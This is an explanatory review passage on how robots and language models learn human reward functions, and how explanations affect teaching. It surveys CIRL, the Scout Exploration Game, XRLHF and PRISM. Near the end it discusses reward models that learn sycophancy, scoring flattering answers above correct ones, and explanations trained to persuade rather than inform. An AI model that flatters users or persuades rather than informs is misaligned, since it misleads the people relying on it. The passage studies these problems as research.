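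The robot also never asks whether the named feature matters. A teacher who doesn't care about the laptop might still steer around it only because the robot mentioned it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether the person cares about the feature, then collect demonstrations.

### From simulated teachers to real ones

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated robot arm that had to keep a cup upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these goals, then up to five more in response to the robot's questions. The researchers scored each learned reward function by the average true reward of the 20 test paths it rated highest, scaled by the range of true rewards across all test paths.

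When the teacher had neglected one goal, ASQ beat questions about randomly chosen features in all four cases and did nearly as well as a version given the identity of the neglected feature. When the teacher had neglected two goals, ASQ still had an advantage, but its size varied. Neglecting the height above the table did little harm, because paths that served the other three goals often stayed low anyway. An agent can therefore behave well without supervision on a feature, and asking about that feature then helps little.

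In the study with people, 12 participants each taught a real robot arm by guiding it by hand under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it first carried the mug along the path it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features in every condition, for a total of 216. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the robot's score changed.

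| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Mean change in normalised reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the uncertain feature | 0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and it was the only condition in which the new demonstrations improved the reward on average. The gain was small, about 2% of the range of possible rewards. Workload did not differ significantly.

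People who liked seeing the robot's path said it gave them something concrete to correct, but they often misjudged which feature was the problem. By contrast, most of those who heard the feature's name said they focused on that feature.

### What caused the improvement

In the main comparison, the researchers weighted the new demonstrations as evidence about a feature only when the robot had named it, because in the other conditions the robot couldn't know what the person was concentrating on. The comparison therefore changes both the explanation and the weighting, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the explanation on people's teaching.

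Merker and colleagues therefore tried other combinations. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, almost the same as in the unguided condition. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences still favoured the explanation but were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Most of the measured benefit thus came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations.

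The demonstrations changed, but not in a way that clearly helped. Naming the laptop barely changed people's average distance from it, and they controlled the other features less tightly, as expected if they were concentrating on the laptop. The name of a feature doesn't tell a teacher which mistake the robot is making, so people's distances from the laptop also varied more. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could.

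Two parts of the design limit what the study can show about a robot in someone's home. The explanation always named the right feature, so participants never faced a misleading question. The researchers also told participants about all four goals at the start and reminded them before each condition. This made sure everyone cared about the laptop, but it also gave the unguided group most of what an explanation would have told them. An explanation might help more when a teacher has forgotten a goal, but participants in this study weren't correcting their own oversights, because the initial demonstrations didn't come from them.

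### Which reward explanations people understand

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides the ways a robot can describe its reward function into two groups. In the first, the robot describes features and weights. It can give the full list, give only the most important entries, or combine several features into one broader concept. In the second, the robot uses behaviour to explain the reward. It can show its best and worst paths, its choices in important situations, or how much each part of the reward contributes to a choice.

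They also propose four tests of whether a person has understood. People describe the robot's priorities in their own words, pick out and weight the relevant features from a list, choose the path the robot would consider best, or demonstrate that path themselves. The last test has the score

1 − (R(best path) − R(person's path)) / R(best path)

If the robot's weights are (1, 1) and the person demonstrates path A instead of path B, the score is 1 − (7 − 5)/7, or 0.71.

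Sanneman and Shah predicted that lists of features would work better for simple reward functions, and examples of behaviour for complex ones. The experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) don't support the second prediction for rewards with many features. As the number of features grew, people understood less and reported more workload, but showing them the reward directly remained effective. Explaining the reward through broader concepts was the next most effective method. It also reduced workload for the more complex rewards, whereas giving full or nearly full information increased it.

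In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) found that agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's has two separate components: whether the features and weights match, and whether they lead to the same behaviour. Someone could therefore remember every weight and still fail to predict that the robot will reach over the laptop. Sanneman also warns that the broader concepts have to suit the task and the user.

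Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate such concepts automatically. If X stands for the original features, Y for the reward and Z for the simplified description, their method looks for the description that maximises

I(Y; Z) − λ · I(X; Z)

The first term measures how much the description reveals about the reward, and the second measures how much detail it keeps about the features. Increasing λ makes the description simpler. If a robot gives a laptop, a phone and a tablet weights of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, it can describe them together as "electronics, about 3" and lose very little information. Adding a fork with a weight of zero to the same group would mislead people.

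In experiments on moving through a grid and collecting coloured samples, people reported more workload when the description kept more detail, and ranked the features less accurately when it predicted the reward less well. A ranking's score was the number of pairwise comparisons it shared with the true ranking, divided by the number of distinct comparisons in the two rankings combined. For example, if the true order is tilt, laptop, speed and a person answers tilt, speed, laptop, the rankings share two of four distinct comparisons, so the score is 0.5. Descriptions that predicted the reward well also helped people work out the best behaviour in the grid, but not in the colour task, where the display was harder to read.

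Combining forms of explanation may help too. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested 124 people on their understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants saw heatmaps of what the agent attended to, bars showing the kinds of reward it expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

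If a neural network computes the reward, there may be no short list of weights to show. Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), instead pair something the agent did with an alternative from the same starting point. In their illustration, a car that drives straight earns 4 and one that swerves earns 2, so a viewer can guess that the network penalises swerving. Their algorithm looks for short pairs with similar behaviour but different rewards. They tested the pairs on a second neural network that stood in for a person, and it learned to predict rewards better from them, though not perfectly. This shows that the pairs contain useful information, but not that people could extract it.

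### What acceptance verifies

A tester who accepts an explanation confirms only that the numbers look right for the listed features in the situation tested. But REVEALE treats the accepted explanation as exactly correct and discards every reward function that would have produced a different one. When the reward is a weighted sum and the explanation is its gradient, the explanation is the same in every situation, so one acceptance permanently fixes how the features trade off. Suppose the tester glances at weights of (1, 0.3), sees that distance from the laptop counts for something, and accepts. Path A then scores 5 and path B scores 4.9, so the robot takes path A and carries the coffee over the laptop.

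A tester would accept a one-sentence explanation even more easily. "I try to keep away from the laptop" is true of any robot with a positive weight on distance from the laptop, including this one. The tester can learn from such a sentence that a feature is missing or has the wrong sign, but needs numbers or an example to judge whether its weight is large enough.

With a neural network, an explanation of one situation may not apply to another. Suppose the network penalises the arm only when it comes within 30 centimetres of the laptop. When the arm is a metre away, a small movement doesn't change the penalty, so the gradient for distance is zero. The gradient would also be zero if the network ignored the laptop, so a tester who asks only about that situation can't tell the two networks apart. Asking about several situations helps, but REVEALE takes them all from the recorded data, in which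 the arm may never have come close to the laptop.

An explanation can also look complete even if it omits a concern that nobody included among the features. ASQ's language model can create such a gap because it is instructed to leave out any feature whose relevance is unclear.

An agent can learn the wrong policy even when its reward function is correct, as Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents showed. So before leaving the coffee robot alone with the laptop, its owner should look at its weights and also test it by giving it an empty cup, putting the laptop in its way, and watching which path it takes.

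## Learning a person's priorities while explaining plans

The owner of the coffee robot had to check its weights before leaving it to work. A robot can also learn the weights during the task by proposing a plan, explaining it, and adjusting its estimate of the weights when the person accepts or rejects the plan. The person can choose answers that will teach the robot something, and the robot can interpret the answers as chosen for that purpose.

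### A game in which only the person knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this situation as a two-player game in which a person and a robot share one reward function.

1. Chance picks a starting state and a set of numbers, θ, that determines the reward function. The person sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each possible θ is.
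2. Both players see the current state s and choose actions, a for the person and b for the robot.
3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), and see what the other did.
4. The state changes, and they return to step 2.

The robot has to infer θ from the person's actions. Because the two players share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

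Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to fix two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that copies its owner's reward function might end up trying to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot maximises the owner's reward instead. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as though the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

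They illustrate the second flaw with a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.52, so the person likes paperclips slightly more. Acting alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. Suppose also that the robot starts with every θ equally likely and assumes the person chose as if working alone. It would then conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, for a total of 47.8. If the person makes one of each item instead, their own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, so the person raises it by more than 3 by giving up 0.04 on their own items.

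Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the behavior that would be best for a person acting alone is not always the best way to teach a robot. They also prove that there is a best pair of policies in which the robot tracks only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible θ. This makes a best pair much easier to compute than in most games with hidden information, though it can still be very hard. The result assumes that the person and robot can coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. In practice, a robot's owner won't have agreed on a code with it, so the robot needs a realistic model of how people teach.

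### The Scout Exploration Game

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this kind of learning with real people. In their computer game, a person commands three robot scouts that must find a safe path from the bottom right corner of a 20-by-20-tile map to the top left. The scouts can see what a tile contains only when they are close to it.

The scouts pursue four goals along the way: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting gold bricks. The goals conflict, since every detour for gold takes time. The person sees how much each goal matters, as weights that add up to 100%. The scouts don't see these weights and begin by assuming 25% for each goal.

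Each round has five steps.

1. The scouts observe the tiles around them and plan their routes.
2. Each scout proposes a route to the person and, in some versions of the game, explains it.
3. The person accepts or rejects each of the three proposals.
4. The scouts update their shared estimate of the weights.
5. A scout whose proposal the person accepted follows it as far as the map allows. The others follow new plans based on the updated weights.

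The scouts make only one set of proposals per round. If they kept proposing until the person agreed, the person would in effect be controlling them remotely.

To rate a plan, the scouts simulate how the game would end if they followed it, averaging over several guesses about the unseen tiles. This gives a score f for each goal, and the plan's value is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄, the same kind of weighted sum as in the earlier experiments.

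The scouts always propose the plan they currently rate best. Proposing a plan they were unsure about might teach them more, but Yuan and colleagues worried that it would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they had learned so far. If all three scouts propose routes that avoid the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about bombs can see that their weights are wrong.

### What an answer implies

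The scouts interpret answers with a formula in two parts. The literal part assumes that people tend to accept a proposal if it serves their goals better than leaving it out. If V is the value of the scouts' plans with the proposal and V′ their value without it, then

P(accept) = e^(βV) / (e^(βV) + e^(βV′))

This applies the same noisily rational model to two options. The scouts treat the three answers as independent, so they multiply the three probabilities.

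An invented example shows how much one answer can reveal. A robot assigns equal probability to two possible weightings of time and resources by its user, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). It proposes a plan that gains 1 point for time and loses 1 for resources. The plan is worth 0.6 to the first kind of user and −0.6 to the second. With β = 2, the first kind would accept it with probability 0.77 and the second with probability 0.23. One acceptance raises the probability of the first weighting from 0.50 to 0.77, and a second raises it to 0.92.

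Now suppose that the user misreads the plan 30% of the time, and then answers as someone with the other weighting would. The first kind of user accepts with probability 0.61 and the second with probability 0.39, so one acceptance raises the robot's belief that the user is the first kind only to 0.61. A robot that didn't allow for misreading would still raise its belief to 0.77, which would be too confident. If an explanation such as "this saves time but misses the gold" prevents the misreading, the robot learns much more from the same click.

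The scouts don't keep a probability for each possible weighting. They keep a single estimate and move it a little after each answer:

change in w = α · β · (f for the person's answer − f expected under the current weights)

Here α is the step size. If the robot in the example starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5), it predicts a 50% chance that the user will accept the plan. With α = 0.1, if the user accepts, the weights move to (0.6, 0.4).

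### Why a helpful teacher chose that answer

The second part of the formula treats the person as a teacher, who knows roughly how the scouts will react to each answer and prefers answers that bring their weights closer to the truth. If d is the distance between the true weights and the weights that the scouts would reach after an answer, then

P(answer) is proportional to e^(−β₂d²)

The number β₂ describes how strongly the person favours helpful answers. Three proposals give eight possible combinations of "accept" and "reject", and the scouts work out where each would take them.

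A user's preferences can favor accepting a plan even when rejecting it would better correct the robot's estimate of those preferences. Suppose the user's weights on time and resources are (0.55, 0.45), but the robot's estimate is (0.9, 0.1). A plan that gains a point of time and loses a point of resources is worth 0.1 to this user, so if they judged only the plan, they should be slightly more likely to accept it than reject it. But accepting would push the robot's weight on time even higher, so a helpful teacher would reject the plan. Similarly, MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's judgements of a virtual dog depended on what it had been doing before.

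The scouts don't know the true weights, so they can't calculate d exactly. They first make the literal update and use the result in place of the true weights. They then compare the change caused by the person's answer with the average change they would expect from a helpful teacher, and move the weights further in the direction of the difference. In the two-goal example, with β₂ = 10, this second step takes the weights from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.72, 0.28). When there is only one proposal, the second step always goes in the same direction as the first, so the scouts learn more from each answer. With three proposals, the second step can also change the direction of the update.

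Learning more from each answer helps only if the person is actually teaching. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, with the method the scouts later used. They asked 20 university students to teach a program which tiles on a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. At each step, the students saw the program's current estimate and ten arrows on randomly chosen tiles, and picked the arrow they thought would help the program most. Every student taught two versions of the program, one that learned only from the chosen arrow and one that also made inferences from why the student had picked it over the others.

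The second version learned the rewards more accurately and collected more reward on all five maps. When the researchers replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random, the learner still treated the choices as informative, so the advantage disappeared and the results became much more variable. The learner also learned less from students than from a simulated teacher whose behavior exactly matched its model.

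In other tests, the simulated teacher deliberately picked the least helpful examples. A learner that knew this still made steady progress, while one that took the examples at face value barely improved. Knowing how a teacher chooses examples can therefore help a learner even when the teacher is unhelpful, but the learner has to know which kind of teacher it has. A robot in someone's home could easily get this wrong, because its owner may teach carefully one minute and click "accept" just to dismiss a message the next.

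### What explanations changed in the scout game

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students from two Californian universities to three versions of the game. In the first, the scouts showed each proposed route on the map without giving a reason. In the second, they added one sentence about the route's main benefit, such as being among the best 1% for saving time. In the third, they also described the drawbacks, such as less exploration and less gold, and how their estimate of the weights was changing.

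The system also adapted its wording. Participants rated their satisfaction after each round, and the system used the ratings to choose among sentence templates. It shortened explanations when it repeated them.

The researchers measured learning by comparing the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of pairs of goals that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts had about 60% of the pairs in the right order, and 0.5 means about 75%.

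| | No explanation | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scouts' weights and the true weights | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| People's estimates of the scouts' weights | Did not improve | Improved | Improved, and were the most accurate |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

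Explanations helped the scouts learn. The gap between the groups was significant a quarter of the way through the game (p < 0.001) and lasted until the end. The scouts used the same learning algorithm in all three groups, so they must have learned more because people gave more informative answers. This is better evidence that explanations improve teaching than Merker and colleagues' robot arm study, in which most of the benefit came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations.

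Full explanations did not help the scouts significantly more than brief ones, and they added about ten minutes to the game. However, they did help people understand the scouts. Every two rounds, participants estimated the scouts' current weights by moving four sliders. From the middle of the game onwards, the full-explanation group estimated them more accurately than both other groups. The brief-explanation group was more accurate than the group without explanations only at the end (p = 0.026).

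So people could understand the robots better without teaching them better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy with the map and three separate proposals to use the extra detail. Or the detail may have been useless because participants could only accept or reject each proposal, and a rough idea of it was enough to do that. The second problem would matter less in an interface where people could correct a weight directly. In this game, someone who saw from the explanation that the scouts gave gold a weight of 40% instead of 10% could only wait for a proposal that collected too much gold and reject it.

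Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers measured it by asking participants how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so participants in any group had little reason to distrust them. The result doesn't show how explanations affect trust in a robot that can fail badly.

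### How far the scout results reach

The participants taught the scouts priorities that the researchers had assigned, rather than their own. Each participant received one of seven sets of weights, which stayed on the screen during the game. In four of the sets, a single goal dominated. A participant who saw that time mattered most, and read that a route was excellent for saving time, could accept the route without thinking much about it. The brief explanations may have worked this way. The owner of a household robot has no such list to consult, and may discover some of their priorities only after seeing a few plans.

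The way the researchers excluded participants also makes the size of the effect less certain. Of the 167 people who passed the entry test, 19 failed attention checks during the game. The researchers then removed another 13 because their alignment scores were far from the rest of the group, which left 45 people in each group. Alignment was the outcome the study measured, and the researchers removed four people who got no explanations, two who got brief ones and seven who got full ones. The large difference between no explanation and some explanation probably doesn't depend on these exclusions, but the smaller difference between 0.4 and 0.5 might.

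The study also can't show how much the helpful-teacher part of the formula contributed, because the scouts used it in every group. The evidence for that part comes from the 20 students in the 2021 experiment. Yuan and colleagues left it to later work to test whether better-aligned scouts perform the task better.

### Keeping track of what the robot believes

To teach a robot well, a person needs to know what it has already learned. The user who rejected a slightly good plan could do so only because they knew that the robot overvalued time. Li, Shi and colleagues point out in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (AAAI 2026) that earlier versions of the cooperative game let the person see the robot's belief directly. Their method instead models a person who must infer that belief from the robot's actions.

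The model uses a particle filter, a standard technique for tracking something hidden with a large set of guesses.

1. It starts with 100 guesses about the robot's belief.
2. After each round, it updates every guess in the way the robot would have updated its belief.
3. It gives more weight to the guesses that best explain the robot's next action.
4. It draws a new set of 100 guesses, in which the better ones appear more often.

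Suppose the two are cooking together, and the robot fetches lettuce. This adds weight to the guesses in which the robot expects to make a salad. If the person wants soup, they now have a reason to fetch stock, which only the soup needs, before the onions, which could go in either dish. The person in the model chooses actions in the noisily rational way, taking into account how each would affect the robot's belief. In its own calculations, the robot assumes that the person already knows its belief. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that the two should eventually agree.

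They tested the method in two simulated worlds. In ChefWorld, the robot has to work out which dish the person is making and help choose the ingredients. In GridWorld, both players move around a grid in which the person likes some points and dislikes others. In both worlds, the new method brought the robot closer to the person's true preferences than three existing methods did. A method that also models people as noisily rational, but ignores their estimate of the robot's belief, did almost as well. This suggests that much of the improvement over older methods came from allowing for human error.

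Li and colleagues also varied the simulated person's reliability, β. At β = 0.5, the person acted so erratically that their estimate of the robot's belief never settled. At higher values, the estimate eventually matched the robot's actual belief, after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. But the robot learned the person's true preference better at β = 5 than at β = 10.

Li and colleagues conclude that the person must act in ways that distinguish their real preference from the alternatives, as well as know the robot's belief. They suggest that highly rational people are less inclined to act this way. This claim is surprising, because the paperclip maker taught the robot by being rational about the total reward. It also rests on ten simulated runs per setting in one small world. The broader conclusion that knowing the robot's belief is not enough fits the scout game, where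 the people who best understood the scouts did not teach them significantly better than the group with brief explanations.

No real people took part, so the particle filter is a hypothesis about how people track a robot's belief. It also needs a lot of evidence, since even the fastest simulated person needed 80 steps, while the scouts' commanders gave feedback in about 16 rounds. Full explanations helped those commanders estimate the scouts' weights by the middle of the game. Describing its estimate in words, when it can, may let a robot inform its teacher faster than leaving the teacher to infer the estimate from its behaviour.

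### Apologising and changing priorities

Scouts explain a plan before they carry it out, which gives the person a chance to stop it. But people object to some actions only after the robot has taken them. *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework called Act-Assess-Apologise for robots that learn a user's priorities from such mistakes.

Their simulated robot has to collect rubbish in a living room and return to its starting point. The researchers laid out the room so that the robot can't do this without pushing a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. Which harm is worse depends on the user, whose priorities the robot doesn't know in advance.

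During training, the robot learns several policies that suit different priorities. It then repeats three steps.

1. **Act.** The robot takes an action under its current policy.
2. **Assess.** It checks whether the user is upset. If so, it looks for a harm that it has just caused, such as a displaced table.
3. **Apologise.** It acknowledges the harm, says what it did to cause it, and promises to avoid it. It then gives that harm a higher priority, which switches it to another policy without further training.

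The priorities are thresholds instead of weights. The robot first tries to reach a minimum score on each goal, and only then tries to improve the scores further. With weights, enough saved time can always make up for running over the cat's tail. Running over the tail subtracts 50 points. A threshold of −50 gives the cat no priority, because the robot meets it even if it runs over the tail. An apology raises the threshold to 0, which the robot can meet only by taking a route that spares the cat.

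The framework worked best when the user minded only one of the two harms. In one layout, the easiest route went over the cat's tail. When a user objected, the robot correctly identified the cause 94% to 100% of the time, and it then avoided the cat's tail in nearly all runs by moving the table instead. In the other layout, the easiest route moved the table. After apologising to a user who minded this, the robot moved the table much less often, but often only because it no longer finished the job. It had never learned the longer route that would have avoided the table. For some initial priorities, the share of runs in which it collected the rubbish and returned fell by 70 percentage points.

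Harland and colleagues consider it desirable to give up the task when the harm is serious enough. A user who only wanted the table left alone might disagree. They would have had no warning from the apology, because the robot promised to avoid a harm without explaining what it would give up to do so. The scouts' full explanations, by contrast, listed what would be given up on each route.

The results were worse for users who minded both harms. In the layout where the easiest route went over the cat's tail, the robot protected the table but disturbed the cat in all 800 runs. It apologised every time and gave the right reason 99% of the time. After the first apology in each series, it said that it could not improve further. A robot that accurately explains a harm may therefore still be unable to avoid repeating it.

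These users were programs that never became upset about anything else, and the robot could always detect their displeasure. Even so, in the layout with the table in the way, the robot often gave the wrong reason to users who minded the cat. Harland and colleagues suggest that a later version could check the reason with the user in conversation. They did not measure whether the templated apologies made real people trust the robot more. The framework also recorded only whether users were upset, so the robot could not distinguish a user who minded the cat far more than the table from one who minded both equally.

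## Explanations in the training of language models

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, composes its own explanations, whereas the apologising robot filled in templates written by its designers. Training changes the model's explanations along with everything else it writes. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt x is the state and the response y is the action, so the policy π(y|x) gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Developers commonly train this policy by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model first learns to imitate a set of good responses. It then trains on scores from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's preference comparisons, much as DeepMind's simulated robot learned to do backflips.

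This reinforcement learning maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the model after imitation alone. The second term penalises the model for drifting from π₀. If training raises a response's probability from 10% to 50%, the logarithm is about 1.6, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.16 points.

In the earlier experiments, a separate procedure usually produced the heatmap or decision tree, and the agent received no reward if the teacher liked it. When a chatbot answers a question and gives its reasons, the same network writes both and the reward model scores them together, so the explanation affects the reward.

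### Tracing a bad response to the preferences behind it

A user who wanted to look professional for a job interview at a relaxed coffee shop asked a model what to wear. The model suggested soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose tee. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced this response to particular comparisons in the reward model's training data. One came from a conversation about comfortable, casual trousers, in which the annotator had reasonably preferred the answer that recommended leggings.

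Their method, XRLHF, explains a response by listing the training examples behind it, and then uses the list to correct the model.

1. The trained model answers 500 new prompts. An existing reward model scores the answers, and those below a threshold count as unsatisfactory. The researchers set the threshold after judging 50 answers by hand, and about a quarter of the answers fell below it.
2. For each unsatisfactory answer, the system ranks the training comparisons by similarity. It adds them to a list, nearest first, until a weighted average of the list reproduces the answer.
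3. It reverses the reward model's training on the listed comparisons.
4. It trains the language model on the corrected reward, but only for the prompts that went badly. On the other prompts, it penalises the model for changing its answers.

The second step relies on the reward model's last layer, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of a list of numbers, φ. Each training comparison has a difference d = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected), and training pushes the reward of these differences up. The system looks for

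φ(bad answer) = ω₁d₁ + ω₂d₂ + …

where the weights ω are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In an invented example with two numbers, the trousers comparison has d₁ = (1, 0), another has d₂ = (0, 1), and the coffee-shop answer has φ = (0.7, 0.3). The answer is then 70% the first comparison and 30% the second, and its reward is the same mixture of theirs. If no exact mixture exists, the system uses the closest point that has one.

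Deleting the listed comparisons and retraining from scratch would be expensive, and the model would lose advice that is useful elsewhere. The comparisons to unlearn made up only about 2% of the reward model's data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's response to one from the model trained by imitation alone. PPO and ReMax are reinforcement learning algorithms used for RLHF.

| Task and model | PPO | PPO with XRLHF | ReMax | ReMax with XRLHF |
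|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT-1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

Liu and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But XRLHF also received extra labels and training, and the main comparisons don't include a version that unlearned the same number of randomly chosen examples, which would show how much the tracing itself contributed. The study also used small models and automated judges.

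XRLHF works without anyone reading the explanation, though a person who did read it could learn something the algorithm can't. The annotator who preferred leggings hadn't made a mistake, because the user wanted casual clothes. The reward model had missed this condition, which a teacher would have supplied by giving a reason.

### Shortcuts in the reward model

A reward model can also make the same mistake across thousands of prompts. If annotators mostly choose responses that agree with the user, the reward model may learn to reward agreement, and it will then score a flattering answer above a correct one. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a shortcut, like the grey patches in the pictures of digits, and groups it with length and tone. The paper's method, PRISM, targets several shortcuts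 together.

PRISM first measures the shortcuts in every response. Simple rules count its length and the variety of its vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. For each pair of responses, PRISM then calculates a similarity K, which is 1 if the two match on every shortcut and close to 0 if they differ widely:

K = α₁e^(−D₁²/ω₁²) + α₂e^(−D₂²/ω₂²) + …

D₁ is the difference between the responses on the first shortcut, ω₁ sets how large a difference counts as large, and the weights α add up to 1. If Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), training minimises

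loss = −log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut)

Without the λ terms, this is the usual loss for preference comparisons. If both responses flatter the user equally and match on everything else PRISM measures, setting λ₁ = 0.1 makes a reward gap of 1 count as only 0.9, so the reward model has to separate the responses more, using something other than the shortcuts. The second term applies to a whole batch, adding 0.25λ₂ to the loss if rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with sycophancy.

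On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for the same base model with ordinary training and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, which contains subtle differences in style and content, PRISM averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. But at the hardest level of RM-Bench, it scored 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, and five of the twelve other models did better.

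Ye and colleagues also found that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length. This confirms the penalty worked, but zero correlation isn't always desirable, since some questions need long answers. GPT-4o's ratings also include helpfulness, and the loss as written discourages rewards from correlating with helpfulness too. PRISM therefore depends on someone choosing the right list of shortcuts, rather than on someone noticing the bad answers, as XRLHF does.

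### Rewarding explanations that improve decisions

Neither method checks whether an explanation helps its reader. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) based the reward on whether it did. Their participants read short posts and decided whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The researchers had GPT-5.4 summarise 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and write a new post from each summary.

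Each explanation listed two to six hints in the form "Look for…" and gave no verdict, but the wording could still point to an answer. For an AI-written post containing the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous", a hint about neatly balanced emotional contrasts would suggest a machine, while one about informal emotive language would suggest a person.

1. Three commercial models wrote hints for 2,712 posts. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with the help of these hints, and 51.3% of the decisions were correct.
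2. The researchers trained a simulator, made of five small networks, to predict how people would answer when shown a given post and set of hints.
3. Qwen 3.6, an open model, wrote eight sets of hints for each of a new group of posts. The simulator estimated the probability q that a reader would decide correctly, and reinforcement learning favoured the sets that scored above the average of the eight.
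4. In the final test, 693 people made 7,455 decisions about 678 further posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to hints from one of four training methods.

The reward in the third step was 1 + log q, with a floor of −5. Hints that gave readers an 80% chance of being right earned 0.78, while hints that gave them a 10% chance earned −1.30. Confidently misleading hints therefore earned much less than useless ones. The simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on posts it had not seen before, but only 60.8% when it was given the posts without the hints, so the hints clearly affected what people decided.

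| What the training rewarded | Correct decisions | On human posts | On AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Decisions by a model playing the reader | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Another model's preference between hints | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

These figures are estimates that allow for differences between people and posts. The method trained on human decisions significantly outperformed each alternative (p ≤ 0.001). The model in the third row learned to identify the author correctly 85.7% of the time, yet its readers did little better than chance. In the fourth row, the model acting as judge usually preferred hints about human-sounding features, even when a machine had written the post.

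The study had no group that read the posts without hints, so it can't show that the best hints were better than none. Shu and colleagues also can't tell whether readers came to understand AI writing or just learned to decode the hints. A reader who notices that "balanced" tends to mean AI and "awkward" tends to mean human can answer correctly without examining the post. The reward is the same in both cases, and calculating it requires a known right answer for every training example. Developers often lack such answers in the cases where people most need advice.

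### Learning to persuade

An explanation can earn people's approval by informing them or by persuading them, and persuading them may be easier. This is the main objection to rewarding explanations that people approve of when nobody knows the right answer. Approval is also an unreliable sign of usefulness. Shu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the form of decision support that helped people most received the worst ratings.

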